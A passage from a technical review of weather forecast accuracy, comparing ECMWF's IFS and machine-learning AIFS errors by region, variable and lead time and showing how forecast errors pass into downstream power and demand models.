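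If these extra errors came to a constant 2 K, the global curve would rise only from 2.1 K at day 1 to 2.5 K at day 6. Haiden (2026) found the same pattern in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* by comparing forecasts for the same places with station readings, the temperature analysis and the model's own starting values. Representativeness mismatch dominated at short lead times, while the error of the forecast itself dominated at long ones.

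In some places the mismatch between ERA5 and station measurements still matters after two weeks. *MAUSAM* (2025) tested machine-learning models against 458 weather stations in India. Fifteen days ahead, the models' errors against the stations still differed from their errors against ERA5 by a factor of about two. This is probably because temperature in India varies less from day to day than at higher latitudes, so the forecast error levels off at a low value and never exceeds the mismatch.

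The constant part of the error also makes progress look slower. According to Haiden, the RMSE of five-day 2 m temperature forecasts has fallen by 25% in 30 years, or about 1% a year. At 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, the temperature error has fallen by 40% since 1985.

### Place, season and time of day

The largest temperature errors occur in continental interiors at high latitudes. Haiden compares five-day forecasts for two such regions in 2025, using ECMWF's own analysis as the truth.

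| Day 5, 2025 | US Midwest | Siberia |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (K) | 2.74 | 4.74 |
| Standard deviation of real anomalies (K) | 5.89 | 7.07 |
| Standard deviation of forecast anomalies (K) | 5.72 | 6.55 |
| RMSE divided by standard deviation of real anomalies | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Anomaly correlation | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Siberia's RMSE is 2.0 K larger than the Midwest's, partly because its weather is more variable. If forecasts there had the same relative error as in the Midwest, the RMSE would be 0.47 times the climatological standard deviation of 7.07 K, or 3.3 K. Greater variability therefore explains about 0.6 K of the gap, and poorer forecasts explain the other 1.4 K. Squaring the relative errors gives 22% of the climatological variance for the Midwest and 45% for Siberia. The global curve reaches 45% between days 6 and 7, so a five-day forecast for Siberia has about the same relative error as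 an average global forecast for a day and a half further ahead.

Much of Siberia's extra error starts near the ground. Errors at 850 hPa account for almost 60% of the variation in 2 m temperature errors in the Midwest by day 10, but almost none of it in Siberia at short lead times. Even when the IFS gets the temperature at 850 hPa right, its 2 m temperature forecast for Siberia can be badly wrong, and it tends to be too warm in severe cold. Better forecasts of the large-scale flow would do little to reduce these errors.

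Cold, calm weather causes similar errors elsewhere. The ground loses heat, and a shallow layer of cold air forms under warmer air. A model that mixes the two layers too strongly will be too warm at the surface. *Verification of Operational Weather Prediction Models*, a report by Østvand, Noer and Lillegraven (2026) on the winter of 2025–26 in Norway, describes two regional models with the same 2.5 km grid spacing. The one with less mixing often predicted the lowest temperatures better, but both were persistently too warm. Public forecasts based on the model with less mixing drew complaints because they were far too warm in some very cold places.

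Small errors can also matter a lot near freezing. On 21 February 2026, the Norwegian model was about one degree too cold, so it predicted freezing rain over too large an area. Forecasters issued an aviation warning that was probably unnecessary.

Temperature forecast errors in Norway are generally smaller in summer than in winter, and smaller on the coast than inland. ECMWF's station maps for 2025 show that night-time errors on day 5 increase with latitude, distance from the sea and terrain complexity. In some areas a substantial part of the error is bias, which depends strongly on the season, so a correction fitted to summer forecasts could make winter forecasts worse.

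Time of day can distort an error curve even when the forecast is no less accurate at night. Mariya's persistence forecast has an RMSE of 3.58 K after 12 hours but 1.73 K after 24 hours, because the sun is back in the same position after a full day. The IFS follows the daily cycle, and its error curve has no such bump. Comparing errors at the same hour of the day is still safer for a downstream model, since forecasts 24 and 36 hours ahead differ in time of day as well as lead time.

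### Unusually bad forecasts

ECMWF counts an ensemble forecast of 2 m temperature as having a large error when its CRPS exceeds 5 K, which for a single forecast would mean an error of more than 5 K. Haiden and colleagues report that the share of forecasts with large errors fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years. The share is about twice as high in winter as in summer, although the difference is shrinking.

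Forecasts tend to be bad in many places on the same days. Mariya tested this by giving each IFS forecast a range that should contain the true temperature 90% of the time. On one day in twenty, the ranges from most methods contained the true temperature over no more than 85–89% of the globe. The shortfall was modest, but with the simplest local method, the variance of this daily share was three to nine times what independent errors would produce. Rescaling all of a day's errors by a single number removed at least 93% of the excess variance, which shows that errors are larger across much of the globe on some days than on others. The rescaling cannot improve a forecast because it uses the true weather.

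### Jumps between successive runs

A forecast for a given day changes with each new run, and some of that change is unavoidable. If every run made the best possible use of the data, each revision would be unrelated to the error that remained, and the squared errors would add up:

(older RMSE)² = (newer RMSE)² + (RMS revision)²

Based on the global temperature curve, the typical revision would be 0.34 K from the two-day to the one-day forecast, and about 0.8 K from the six-day to the five-day forecast. A series of forecasts that never changed would therefore be a bad sign, because it would mean new observations were having no effect.

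Real forecasts for a given time also flip back and forth as that time approaches. Haiden measures this by adding up the absolute changes from the four-day forecast through to the final analysis and comparing the total with the overall change between those two. Suppose the successive forecasts for one afternoon are 12, 11, 9 and 8 °C, and the analysis is 8 °C. The changes add up to 4 °C, the same as the overall change, because there were no reversals. If the forecasts were 12, 7, 11 and 6 °C, with the same analysis, the changes would add up to 16 °C, four times the overall change.

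In the winter of 2025–26, AIFS forecasts of 850 hPa temperature were about 20% less jumpy than those of the IFS, though the two differed little up to day 3. Up to day 5, the AIFS was about as steady as the mean of the IFS ensemble, which is smooth because it averages many forecasts. The AIFS may therefore be steadier partly because its fields are smoother.

ECMWF tracks the RMS difference in 500 hPa height between runs a day apart. In the year to July 2025, the difference between six-day and five-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere reached its lowest value so far. There was no comparable drop over Europe.

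### Upgrades to the IFS

ECMWF introduced Cycle 49r1 of the IFS on 12 November 2024. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier say it improved upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Among other changes, the analysis now uses 2 m temperature measurements from weather stations directly, and the ensemble better represents uncertainty near the ground.

Haiden and colleagues report that the effect on 2 m temperature was largest in the northern winter, when the CRPS improved by 11% at day 1 but only 2% at day 10. More accurate initial conditions matter less once chaos has amplified the errors that remain, so an upgrade that clearly improves tomorrow's forecast may hardly change next week's. The number of large temperature and wind errors in the northern extratropics fell by about 10%.

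Cycle 50r1 followed in May 2026. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that in tests the new cycle reduced ensemble errors in 2 m temperature by 1–5% outside the tropics but increased them by 1–5% in the tropics. ECMWF expects a larger improvement in 2027 from Cycle 51r1, which will retune how the model treats evaporation from plants.

Finer grids have brought smaller gains so far. ECMWF also runs a version of the IFS with a grid spacing of 4.4 km instead of 9 km, out to five days ahead. The 4.4 km version's errors in 2 m temperature and 10 m wind are a few per cent smaller.

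### Machine-learning forecasts

The AIFS has reduced forecast error more than recent upgrades to the IFS have. ECMWF put the single-forecast version into operation in February 2025 and the ensemble version in July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report that its medium-range errors are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the IFS for most variables. The error in global temperature forecasts grows by about 0.22 K a day at day 5, so a 10% cut is equivalent to a little more than half a day of lead time. For the large-scale flow, Haiden and colleagues estimate that machine-learning forecasts have a lead of about a third of a day.

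Part of the temperature gain comes from near the ground, since at short lead times the AIFS ensemble improved on the IFS for 2 m temperature but not for 850 hPa temperature. Haiden notes that the AIFS training data included ECMWF's analysis of the land surface. In the winter of 2024–25, the AIFS improved forecasts in Scandinavia, though they remained poor. The improvement did not come only from smaller bias. Outside the tropics, the AIFS ensemble typically has 10–20% fewer large temperature errors in winter, and occasionally 50% fewer.

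Results for mountains are mixed. Haiden found the AIFS worse than the IFS in complex terrain, which fits the AIFS's coarser 31 km grid. But Gascon (2026), in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, found that the AIFS clearly outperformed both the 9 km and 4.4 km versions of the IFS three days ahead on mountain tops in winter. In summer heat, it gave many more false alarms in complex terrain. An average over all mountain stations may not apply to a particular summit or valley.

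Wind forecasts provide the strongest evidence against a general AIFS advantage. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared the two ensembles at 9,246 stations worldwide from July to November 2025. The raw IFS forecasts of 10 m wind were substantially better at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. This conflicts with an earlier finding by ECMWF's advisory committee that the AIFS was better for wind, especially over Europe and flat land. Part of the conflict may be due to the different mix of stations and to the use of the nearest grid point, which puts the AIFS's 31 km grid at a disadvantage. Statistical correction based on past observations removed most of the IFS's advantage.

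The choice of data set used as truth can reverse a ranking for temperature too. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* gives day 1 errors of 0.42 K for Google's FGN, 0.48 K for GraphCast, 0.54 K for the IFS and 0.62 K for Pangu-Weather. But in two-day forecasts from 2020, *Beyond the record* (2026) found that the best model for temperature depended on whether the forecasts were scored against ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. For record heat and cold, every machine-learning model did better than the IFS when scored against ERA5 and worse when scored against the IFS's own analysis. A gap of a few per cent between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate, unless the gap also appears at independent stations.

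Some newer models are trained directly on station measurements. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google model that issues a new global forecast every hour. Its developers trained it partly on station temperatures and withheld 5% of the land stations for testing. At the withheld stations, its temperature errors were substantially lower than those of competing global models. Training on stations reduces the mismatch described above because the model can account for a location's height and surroundings.

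### Other weather centres

ECMWF's IFS leads other centres' models in forecasting the large-scale flow by about a third of a day. ECMWF often has no such lead in forecasts of conditions near the ground, especially at short lead times. In Haiden's comparison of ensembles on a common 0.5° grid, physics-based forecasts of 2 m temperature from Germany's weather service, DWD, were better than ECMWF's up to day 4. Haiden attributes this mostly to DWD's adaptive parameter tuning, which keeps adjusting uncertain settings in the model to reduce its errors.

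Regional models can also do better within their forecast range. In Norway, the 2.5 km model forecast temperature better than the IFS on average in the winter of 2025–26, but its forecasts extend only 66 hours ahead. A user in Norway who needs days 1 to 6 might therefore combine two sources, and would have to expect the errors to change abruptly at the switch between them.

### How smoothing lowers the RMSE

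A model can lower its RMSE by blurring weather whose position it cannot predict. If a front is equally likely to leave a town at 0 °C or 10 °C, a forecast of 0 °C is right half the time and 10 °C out the other half, so its RMSE is √50 = 7.1 °C. A forecast of 5 °C is always 5 °C out, so its RMSE is 5 °C, or 29% lower. The 5 °C forecast avoids the double penalty for misplaced weather, but it contains no more information about the front.

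The ensemble mean's advantage over a single forecast grows with lead time, because the positions of weather systems become less certain and the mean blurs the features on which the members disagree. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* gives errors in 850 hPa temperature for both kinds of IFS forecast. At day 1 they are nearly equal, at 0.634 K for the single forecast and 0.630 K for the ensemble. At day 10 the single forecast's error is 3.63 K and the ensemble's is 2.76 K, which is 24% lower.

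Many developers train machine-learning models that issue a single forecast by running them several steps ahead and penalising the squared error at each step. This trains the models to remove features that are unpredictable over that period. DWD tried this with AICON, a model with a 13 km grid that it has used operationally since March 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that training over eight three-hour steps, or 24 hours, weakened small-scale features. They went back to training on one step at a time, and the model is still competitive with DWD's physical model, particularly near the ground.

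Another remedy is to train an ensemble on the CRPS. In the example of the front, a single forecast of either 0 °C or 5 °C has an average CRPS of 5 °C, so blurring doesn't improve the score. An ensemble with half its members at 0 °C and half at 10 °C scores 2.5 °C. ECMWF trains the AIFS ensemble on a score of this kind, and the ensemble generally represents fine-scale features much better than the single AIFS forecast does.

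ECMWF made the single forecast less smooth in AIFS v2, released in May 2026. According to Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, its anomalies vary more than those of the previous version, at the cost of a slightly worse RMSE and anomaly correlation. They consider the new version more useful all the same. (A much larger loss, 30% for 2 m temperature in the Arctic, came from changes in the starting data.)

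The error identity limits how much a forecast can gain by shrinking all its anomalies equally. The best uniform shrinkage lowers the RMSE of a forecast with realistically sized anomalies by 3% at the Midwest's day 5 correlation of 0.88 and by 6% at Siberia's 0.76. These reductions are too small to explain a 10–15% advantage at similar correlations. But blurring only the least predictable features can raise the correlation, which uniform shrinkage leaves unchanged, so smoothing may contribute more than this.

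*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) converts each model's single forecasts into probability forecasts in the same way before scoring them, which removes part of the advantage a model gets from shrunken anomalies. GraphCast still beat the IFS for every variable and lead time in the comparison, so shrunken anomalies don't fully explain its lead. The IFS beat Pangu-Weather for 2 m temperature. For a downstream model that has to predict frost or sudden changes in power, the variability of the forecasts is still worth checking as well as their RMSE.

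## Which weather variables lose accuracy fastest

Between day 1 and day 6, the error in ECMWF's forecasts of 500 hPa height grows about eightfold, while the error in humidity only doubles. Yet the height forecast for day 6 is still good, and the humidity forecast is barely better than climatology. Which of them loses accuracy faster depends on the measure:

- The error ratio is the RMSE at day 6 divided by the RMSE at day 1.
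- The variance lost is the mean squared error as a share of the climatological variance. A perfect forecast would beat climatology by the whole variance, so this share is the part of the possible improvement that the forecast has lost.
- The useful range is the lead time at which the anomaly correlation falls to 0.6.

The table applies all three to the main IFS forecast. The errors are for 2020 and come from *Learning to Advect* (2026), which presents a machine-learning model and lists the IFS for comparison. The IFS has improved since 2020, so the table is useful for ranking the variables but not for estimating today's errors. The day 6 values are interpolated linearly between days 5 and 10, and the useful ranges are also linear interpolations.

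| Variable | RMSE, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 6 | RMSE of climatology | Error ratio | Variance lost by day 6 | Useful range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa surface (m) | 4.96 | 14.2 | 31.4 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 8.4 | 25% | 9.0 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa (K) | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.30 | 3.48 | 2.7 | 44% | 7.9 |
| West–east wind at 850 hPa (m/s) | 1.64 | 2.68 | 3.97 | 4.51 | 5.82 | 2.8 | 60% | 6.9 |
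| Specific humidity at 700 hPa (g/kg) | 0.84 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.9 | 90% | 4.9 |

Humidity, the patchiest of these variables, loses accuracy faster than height, the smoothest. Its correlation falls from 0.735 at day 3 to 0.591 at day 5. The correlation for height is still 0.929 at day 5, passes 0.6 at about day 9, and is 0.514 at day 10. The variance lost is 90% for humidity, (1.59/1.68)², and about 25% for height, (41.5/83.9)². Height has the larger error ratio, however, at 8.4 (41.5/4.96) compared with 1.9 (1.59/0.84) for humidity.

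Height ranks first by a wide margin on the error ratio but last on the other two measures. A high ratio is mostly a sign of a good day 1 forecast, because errors stop growing at √2 times the RMSE of climatology and a small initial error has more room to grow. That limit is 24 times the day 1 error for height, but only 2.8 times for humidity.

Humidity forecasts have already lost 25% of the variance one day ahead, the same share that height forecasts lose by day 6. Humidity also loses the most after day 1. Between days 1 and 6, the share lost rises by 65 percentage points for humidity, 52 for wind, 38 for temperature and 24 for height.

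### How firm the ranking is

The error ratio is the least reliable of the measures because it depends heavily on the day 1 error. The day 1 temperature error here is 0.86 K, about a third more than the 0.63 K in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, probably because these forecasts were scored against ERA5 rather than ECMWF's own analysis. A day 1 error of 0.63 K would raise the temperature ratio from 2.7 to about 3.65.

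GraphCast is a useful check because it starts from ERA5, so it has no such disagreement at the outset. In *Learning to Advect*, its humidity forecasts have a useful range of 6.8 days, almost two days longer than the IFS's, while its height forecasts gain only about half a day. The IFS's poor humidity score is therefore probably due partly to the disagreement between the two analyses, though smoother forecasts may explain some of GraphCast's advantage. But the order of the variables by variance lost and by useful range is the same for both models. It is also the same in the IFS scores for 2022, where humidity has a useful range of 5.2 days. The only change is in the order by error ratio, where temperature and wind are nearly equal and swap places.

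Developers often quote a forecast's useful range for the variable that stays accurate longest. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that its machine-learning system has an "effective lead time" of 9.75 days for the 500 hPa surface. Users should expect a much shorter range for humidity, wind or rain.

### Feature size, approximations and mismatch

The height of a pressure surface varies smoothly over thousands of kilometres, and features that large remain predictable for longest. Wind depends more on small features, which become unpredictable sooner. Away from the tropics and the ground, wind speed is roughly proportional to the slope of the pressure surface. If two waves in that surface are equally tall but one is a third as long, the shorter wave has three times the slope and nine times the wind variance. In Bach, Crisan and Ghil's fit, short waves made up only 2% of the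 saturated error in 500 hPa height. If they were typically a third as long as the others, they would make up about 16% of the error in wind.

Humidity changes even more sharply over short distances, since dry and moist air can lie side by side along a front. In a sign of this, Rasp and colleagues found that the smoother ensemble mean became more accurate than the single forecast after only about 12 hours for wind and humidity, compared with about two days for pressure and temperature.

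Cloud and rain also depend on processes too small for the model's grid. A shower can be narrower than one 9 km grid box, so the IFS estimates the combined effect of showers from the average conditions in the box. For years, the rain it forecast this way stayed where it formed, whereas real showers drift inland from the coast. In *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling describe how the model now passes much of this rain to the part of the code that handles larger clouds, where the wind can carry it and some of it can evaporate. The new version had smaller rainfall errors over Europe when compared with radar measurements for June 2024. The model repeats this kind of error in every forecast, so the error does not need days to grow.

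Instruments sample only a small part of each grid box, which adds to the error from the start. A rain gauge samples a few hundred square centimetres of a grid box that covers about 80 square kilometres. Scoring forecasts against a reanalysis avoids this mismatch, but Rasp and colleagues advise caution with scores based on rainfall from the ERA5 reanalysis, which sometimes differs greatly from gauge measurements.

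Forecasts of variables with these problems have also improved slowly. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ensemble errors in 2 m temperature and 10 m wind fell by 10%, while precipitation skill rose by only 0.5–1%. Scores for cloud cover and dewpoint, a measure of humidity near the ground, hardly changed.

### Precipitation

RMSE is a poor measure for rain because most days are dry and a few are very wet. It favours a forecast of light rain every day, which is only slightly wrong on dry days and avoids being penalised twice for a misplaced downpour, once where it was forecast and once where it fell. ECMWF instead scores rain in its single forecast with the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS), which sorts each day into dry, light or heavy and penalises every wrong category.

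The boundaries depend on the local climate. In Rasp and colleagues' version, a day with less than 0.25 mm is dry, and the wettest third of the remaining days are heavy. The penalties depend on how often it is dry. At a place where half of all days are dry, a third light and a sixth heavy, they are:

| Forecast | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
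| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A forecast of light rain every day gets a penalty of 1 on dry days, which are half of all days, and 3 on days with heavy rain, which are a sixth. Its average penalty is 0.5 × 1 + 3/6 = 1. Forecasting dry weather every day, or heavy rain every day, also gives an average penalty of 1. Skill is 1 minus the average penalty, so a forecast that never changes has zero skill, even if its RMSE is low.

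ECMWF tracks the lead time at which this skill falls below 45% outside the tropics. Haiden and colleagues put it at three to four days for 24-hour rainfall at weather stations. The height forecast in the table above has lost only 3% of the variance at day 3 and about 7% at day 4. The two scores are different kinds of measure, but the gap is wide enough to confirm that rainfall forecasts lose their usefulness much earlier than height forecasts.

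ECMWF uses two thresholds for the ensemble: a CRPS skill of 10% relative to climatology, and a diagonal skill score of 20%, which depends more on how well the forecast separates wetter days from drier ones. The ensemble's skill falls to both at about day 7. ECMWF chose all these thresholds so that the scores would describe skill at around those lead times, and 10% is much lower than 45%, so the results do not show that probability forecasts of rain stay skilful for twice as long as single ones. The thresholds are meant to track whether forecasts improve from year to year.

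Changes in SEEPS skill need careful interpretation because they can reflect changes in the weather as well as in the forecasting system. Skill dipped from 2022, but so did the skill of forecasts made with the fixed ERA5 system, which suggests that the weather had become harder to predict, not that the IFS had become worse. Skill has since recovered.

The AIFS has gained about a day on the IFS by this measure. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the gain to a final step, added during training, that turns negative rainfall values into zero. An earlier version without this step predicted slightly negative rainfall in many places and drizzle in many others. With the step, negative outputs count as "no rain", so the model no longer has to output exactly zero. When the developers retrained the model without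 it, most of the gain disappeared.

For daily rainfall thresholds of 1–10 mm, the AIFS was clearly better than the IFS at separating days that exceeded the threshold from days that did not. Above 10 mm, it predicted too few events and did slightly worse than the IFS. The SEEPS score can hide this weakness, because its "heavy" category may begin at a few millimetres in a fairly dry climate. Someone forecasting floods or reservoir inflow should check the scores for large totals separately.

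### Cloud cover and solar radiation

Cloud cover is the clearest example of a variable whose forecast error starts large. Stations measure it as the share of the sky that is covered, as seen from one point. Haiden and colleagues note that the mismatch between these observations and the model's grid box is considerable, as is the uncertainty of the observations. According to *MAUSAM*, AIFS cloud forecasts for the Indian monsoon missed fine detail that was plain in satellite images of central India. For mid-level cloud, the error grew relatively little with lead time.

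The random part of the IFS's cloud-cover error over Europe rose after an upgrade in 2021 and had not come down again by 2025. Its forecasts of solar radiation improved over the same period, which does not necessarily contradict the cloud-cover result.

The upgrade made the forecast high cloud more often either absent or complete, which is closer to real skies but risks a larger squared error. Suppose the sky is clear half the time and overcast the other half. A constant forecast of 50% cover uses no information about the day's weather and is always wrong by 50 percentage points, so its RMSE is 50 points. A forecast that is always either 0% or 100%, and right 70% of the time, has an RMSE of √0.3, or 55 points. It has to be right more than 75% of the time to have a lower RMSE than the constant forecast.

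The single-forecast AIFS has the opposite fault. Stations most often reported clear or overcast skies in the summer of 2023, but Moldovan and colleagues found that the model predicted too few clear and overcast skies and too many partly cloudy ones. They attribute this to training on squared error.

Radiation depends on how thick the cloud is as well as how much of the sky it covers. Thin ice cloud can cover the whole sky and still let most of the sunlight through. According to Haiden and colleagues, the 2021 upgrade changed both cloud cover and optical depth, a measure of how strongly cloud blocks light, in ways that partly offset each other. The cloud-cover score reflects only the change in cover.

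The two scores also use different observations. For radiation, ECMWF compares its five-day forecasts with satellite measurements of net sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (what arrives minus what the Earth reflects). A satellite averages over an area, as a model does, which reduces the mismatch between forecasts and observations. The forecast errors have reached their lowest level yet relative to those of forecasts from the ERA5 system. Net sunlight at the top of the atmosphere differs from sunlight at the ground, although both respond strongly to cloud.

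Moldovan and colleagues compared forecasts of sunlight at the ground with satellite-based estimates for March to May 2023. In the medium range, AIFS forecasts were about as accurate as IFS forecasts with a lead time one day shorter. The comparison covers only one season, and the score does not measure whether the AIFS gets the rapid switches between sun and shade right. The model's flattened cloud distribution suggests that it may not.

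The baseline matters more for radiation than for most variables because radiation follows predictable daily and seasonal cycles. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* warns that pooling places or times with different climates can create false skill, and recommends a climatology that varies by place and time. A radiation forecast compared with a single all-year average would seem skilful at any lead time.

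### Surface temperature and the air above

A forecast of 2 m temperature can be wrong about the air mass, or only about conditions near the ground. The temperature at 850 hPa is a good guide to the air mass because that level is, in most places, above the layer that warms and cools each day.

Haiden compared the errors at the two levels and found that the link between them becomes much stronger with lead time. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the 2 m error is the 850 hPa error plus an independent local error. If A is the RMSE at 850 hPa and L is the local error, the share of the 2 m error variance that comes from the air mass is

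A² / (A² + L²)

Suppose the local error L stays at 2 K while the air-mass error A follows the values in *Learning to Advect*, growing from 0.86 K at day 1 to 1.94 K at day 5 and 3.73 K at day 10. A's share of the total squared error then rises from 16% to 48% and then 78%.

The 78% is higher than the almost 60% that Haiden found for the US Midwest at day 10, so the local error probably grows too, or the temperature at the ground only partly follows that of the air above. A larger local error would explain why the two errors are barely correlated in Siberia at short lead times. If the local error L were 4 K, the share at day 1 would be only 4%. By day 5, the correlation was similar in both regions.

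Users can use past forecasts to identify and remove a bias that recurs on cold, calm nights. By day 6, more of the error comes from weather systems that arrive early, late or not at all, and local corrections cannot remove that error.

### Wind at 10 metres and at turbine height

Most wind verification uses the 10 m wind because weather stations normally measure wind at that height. Trees, buildings and hills near the instrument strongly affect this wind, and the IFS calculates it from the wind higher up using assumptions about the surface. Changing those assumptions can improve the forecast quickly. Haiden and colleagues report that Cycle 49r1 reduced the CRPS for 10 m wind in the northern winter by 12% at day 1 and 6% at day 10. Part of the gain came from giving the ensemble more spread near the ground.

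That spread turned out to be too large, and some ensemble members had unrealistically strong winds. Cycle 50r1 cut the spread by 15%. In tests, Polichtchouk and colleagues found that the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved by 1–2%, but the CRPS at stations got worse by up to 3%. When they allowed for the mismatch between stations and grid boxes, the wind scores of the two versions were nearly equal. The extra spread had been making up for this mismatch, which is unrelated to uncertainty in the weather. The same allowance halved an apparent loss in rainfall skill. A user who compares ensembles at stations without allowing for the mismatch can therefore prefer one with too much spread.

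Predicting wind power requires wind forecasts at about 100 m or higher, where the wind can behave differently from the wind at 10 m. After sunset the ground cools and the air next to it becomes calm, while the wind at 100 m may stay the same or strengthen. The IFS has tended to forecast 10 m winds that are too strong on such nights, although this bias has decreased. Multiplying a 10 m forecast by a fixed factor to estimate the wind at turbine height would carry over the bias, which may not exist at that height, and would miss the nightly change in the ratio between the two wind speeds.

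Model rankings can also differ between the two heights. Kocsis and Baran found that the raw IFS ensemble was better than the AIFS ensemble for 10 m wind at stations. At 100 m, Moldovan and colleagues found that the single AIFS forecast had about a one-day lead in skill over the IFS in the medium range in 2023. But they scored the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis, which avoids the mismatch at stations, though it is not an independent check. Few instruments measure wind at that height, so the analysis there depends heavily on the model that produces it. Until someone compares both models with measurements from tall masts or turbines, the AIFS's lead at 100 m is less certain than the IFS's lead at 10 m.

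These scores also do not show that wind is more predictable at 100 m than at 10 m. The 850 hPa wind in the table is largely free of the ground's influence, yet its forecast has lost 60% of the variance by day 6. The wind at 100 m depends on that same large-scale flow and on friction and temperature layers below it, so its useful range is unlikely to be much longer than the 6.9 days at 850 hPa.

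## How a weather error becomes an error in a downstream model

How much a weather error affects a downstream model's forecast depends on how steeply the model's output responds to the weather and how large the model's other errors are. For example, forecasting the wind 1 m/s too high can raise a turbine's predicted power by more than 40% when the actual speed is 8 m/s, but has no effect at 14 m/s if the turbine is already at full output.

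### The model's own error and the passed-on error

Let x be the true weather, x̂ the forecast weather and y the actual output. The downstream model turns weather x into a predicted output g(x). Its error splits exactly into two parts:

g(x̂) − y = [g(x) − y] + [g(x̂) − g(x)]

The first bracket is the model's own error, which it would make even with perfect weather data. The second is the error passed on from the weather forecast. Squaring and averaging gives

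MSE = M² + W² + 2C

where M is the RMSE of the model's own error, W is the RMSE of the passed-on error, and C is the average product of the two. The interaction, 2C, is zero if the two errors are unrelated and at least one of them averages zero. It can also be negative. If a model predicts 3% too much power and the wind forecast is weak enough to lower the prediction by 3%, the errors cancel, and a better wind forecast would make the power forecast worse until someone refitted the model.

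As an example without interaction, suppose that electricity demand changes by 1% for each kelvin of temperature, and that the temperature error grows like the IFS's error at 850 hPa. A model for a large region might have its own error of 1.5%, and a model for a single neighbourhood might have its own error of 6%.

| Lead time (days) | Passed-on error, W | Total error, region | Weather's share of MSE, region | Weather's share of MSE, neighbourhood |
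|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% | 1.7% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.30% | 2.0% | 43% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.94% | 2.4% | 63% | 9% |
| 6 | 2.30% | 2.7% | 70% | 13% |

For the region, weather forecast error becomes the main source of error between days 3 and 4. The temperature error grows 2.7-fold from day 1 to day 6, but the total error grows only 1.6-fold, because the model's own error makes up more of the total at first. For the neighbourhood, weather forecast error adds little to the total on any of the six days.

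Real systems differ just as widely in how much weather errors affect them. *Concepts for Automated Machine Learning in Smart Grid Applications* (2021) describes a calibrated turbine power curve whose normalised mean absolute error was 62.6% with forecast winds and 19.6% with perfect ones. But *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) found that temperature data, whether forecast or measured, made almost no difference to demand forecasts for local electricity networks. The effect can also vary within one system. *Evaluation of the impact of multi-source uncertainties* reports that the weather forecast dominates the accuracy of river forecasts at high flows, while the river model contributes most of the uncertainty at low flows.

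The direct way to measure W, the passed-on error, is to run the same model on the forecast weather and again on the observed weather, then take the difference. National Grid did this for British electricity demand, using weather forecasts made 1, 2 and 7 days ahead. The calculation doesn't require the actual demand.

Yan and Li (2025), in *Wind power forecasting error evaluation and decoupling methods*, split the error of a day-ahead wind power forecast further. They replaced the forecast wind with reanalysis wind, then with measured wind, and recorded how far the error fell each time. They attribute the first drop to the weather model's initial conditions and the second to its calculations. These attributions are doubtful because a reanalysis contains no day-ahead forecast error. The first drop therefore probably also includes all the error that developed after the forecast started, and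 the second is probably largely representativeness mismatch.

Their formulas also subtract one error from another, which understates the weather's contribution if the errors are RMSEs. Suppose a perfect weather forecast would lower the downstream model's RMSE from 5% to 4%. If the weather error and the model's own error don't interact, the weather contributes an error of √(5² − 4²) = 3%, rather than the 1% that subtraction gives, and accounts for 36% of the MSE.

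### Slope, curvature and several inputs

For a small input error e, the model's output changes by approximately

g(x + e) − g(x) ≈ g′(x) e + ½ g″(x) e²

where g′ is the slope of the response and g″ its curvature. Keeping only the first term gives the first-order rule that output error ≈ slope × input error. If the input error has an RMSE of s, the passed-on error is

W ≈ |g′| s

If the input errors average zero, the first term averages zero as well, but the second does not, because e² is never negative. It leaves a bias:

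average output error ≈ ½ g″ s²

An unbiased weather forecast can produce a biased power forecast. When the weather error doubles, the error passed on to the power forecast doubles and the bias quadruples, so a bias too small to notice at day 1 can matter by day 6.

Most downstream models have several inputs, whose errors are often correlated. With slopes a₁ and a₂, input errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ between those errors,

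W² ≈ (a₁s₁)² + (a₂s₂)² + 2ρ a₁a₂s₁s₂

When a model has several weather inputs, its squared error includes a squared term for each input and a correlation term for each pair. Suppose the temperature and humidity errors in a summer demand forecast would each cause a 2% error in predicted demand on their own. If they are independent, the total error is 2.8%. But a cold front that arrives later than forecast makes the air both warmer and more humid than predicted, and both errors lower predicted demand. A correlation of 0.5 raises the total to 3.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 would reduce it to 2%. Testing a model's sensitivity to one input at a time doesn't measure this effect of correlation.

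### An idealised turbine

The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed. Take a turbine that follows this rule up to 12 m/s and then stays at its rated power, so that its output as a fraction of capacity is

P(v) = (v/12)³ for v below 12 m/s, and 1 above

At 8 m/s the output is 30% of capacity. The slope is 3v²/12³, or 11.1% of capacity per m/s, so a wind error of 1.2 m/s gives a first-order power error of 13% of capacity, and an error of 2.4 m/s gives 27%. The curvature is 6v/12³, or 2.8% of capacity per (m/s)², so the average biases for these two wind errors are 2% and 8% of capacity.

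Neither rule includes the limit at rated power. The table compares both rules with the exact results for this turbine, assuming that the forecast wind is normally distributed around the true wind. All power errors are percentages of capacity.

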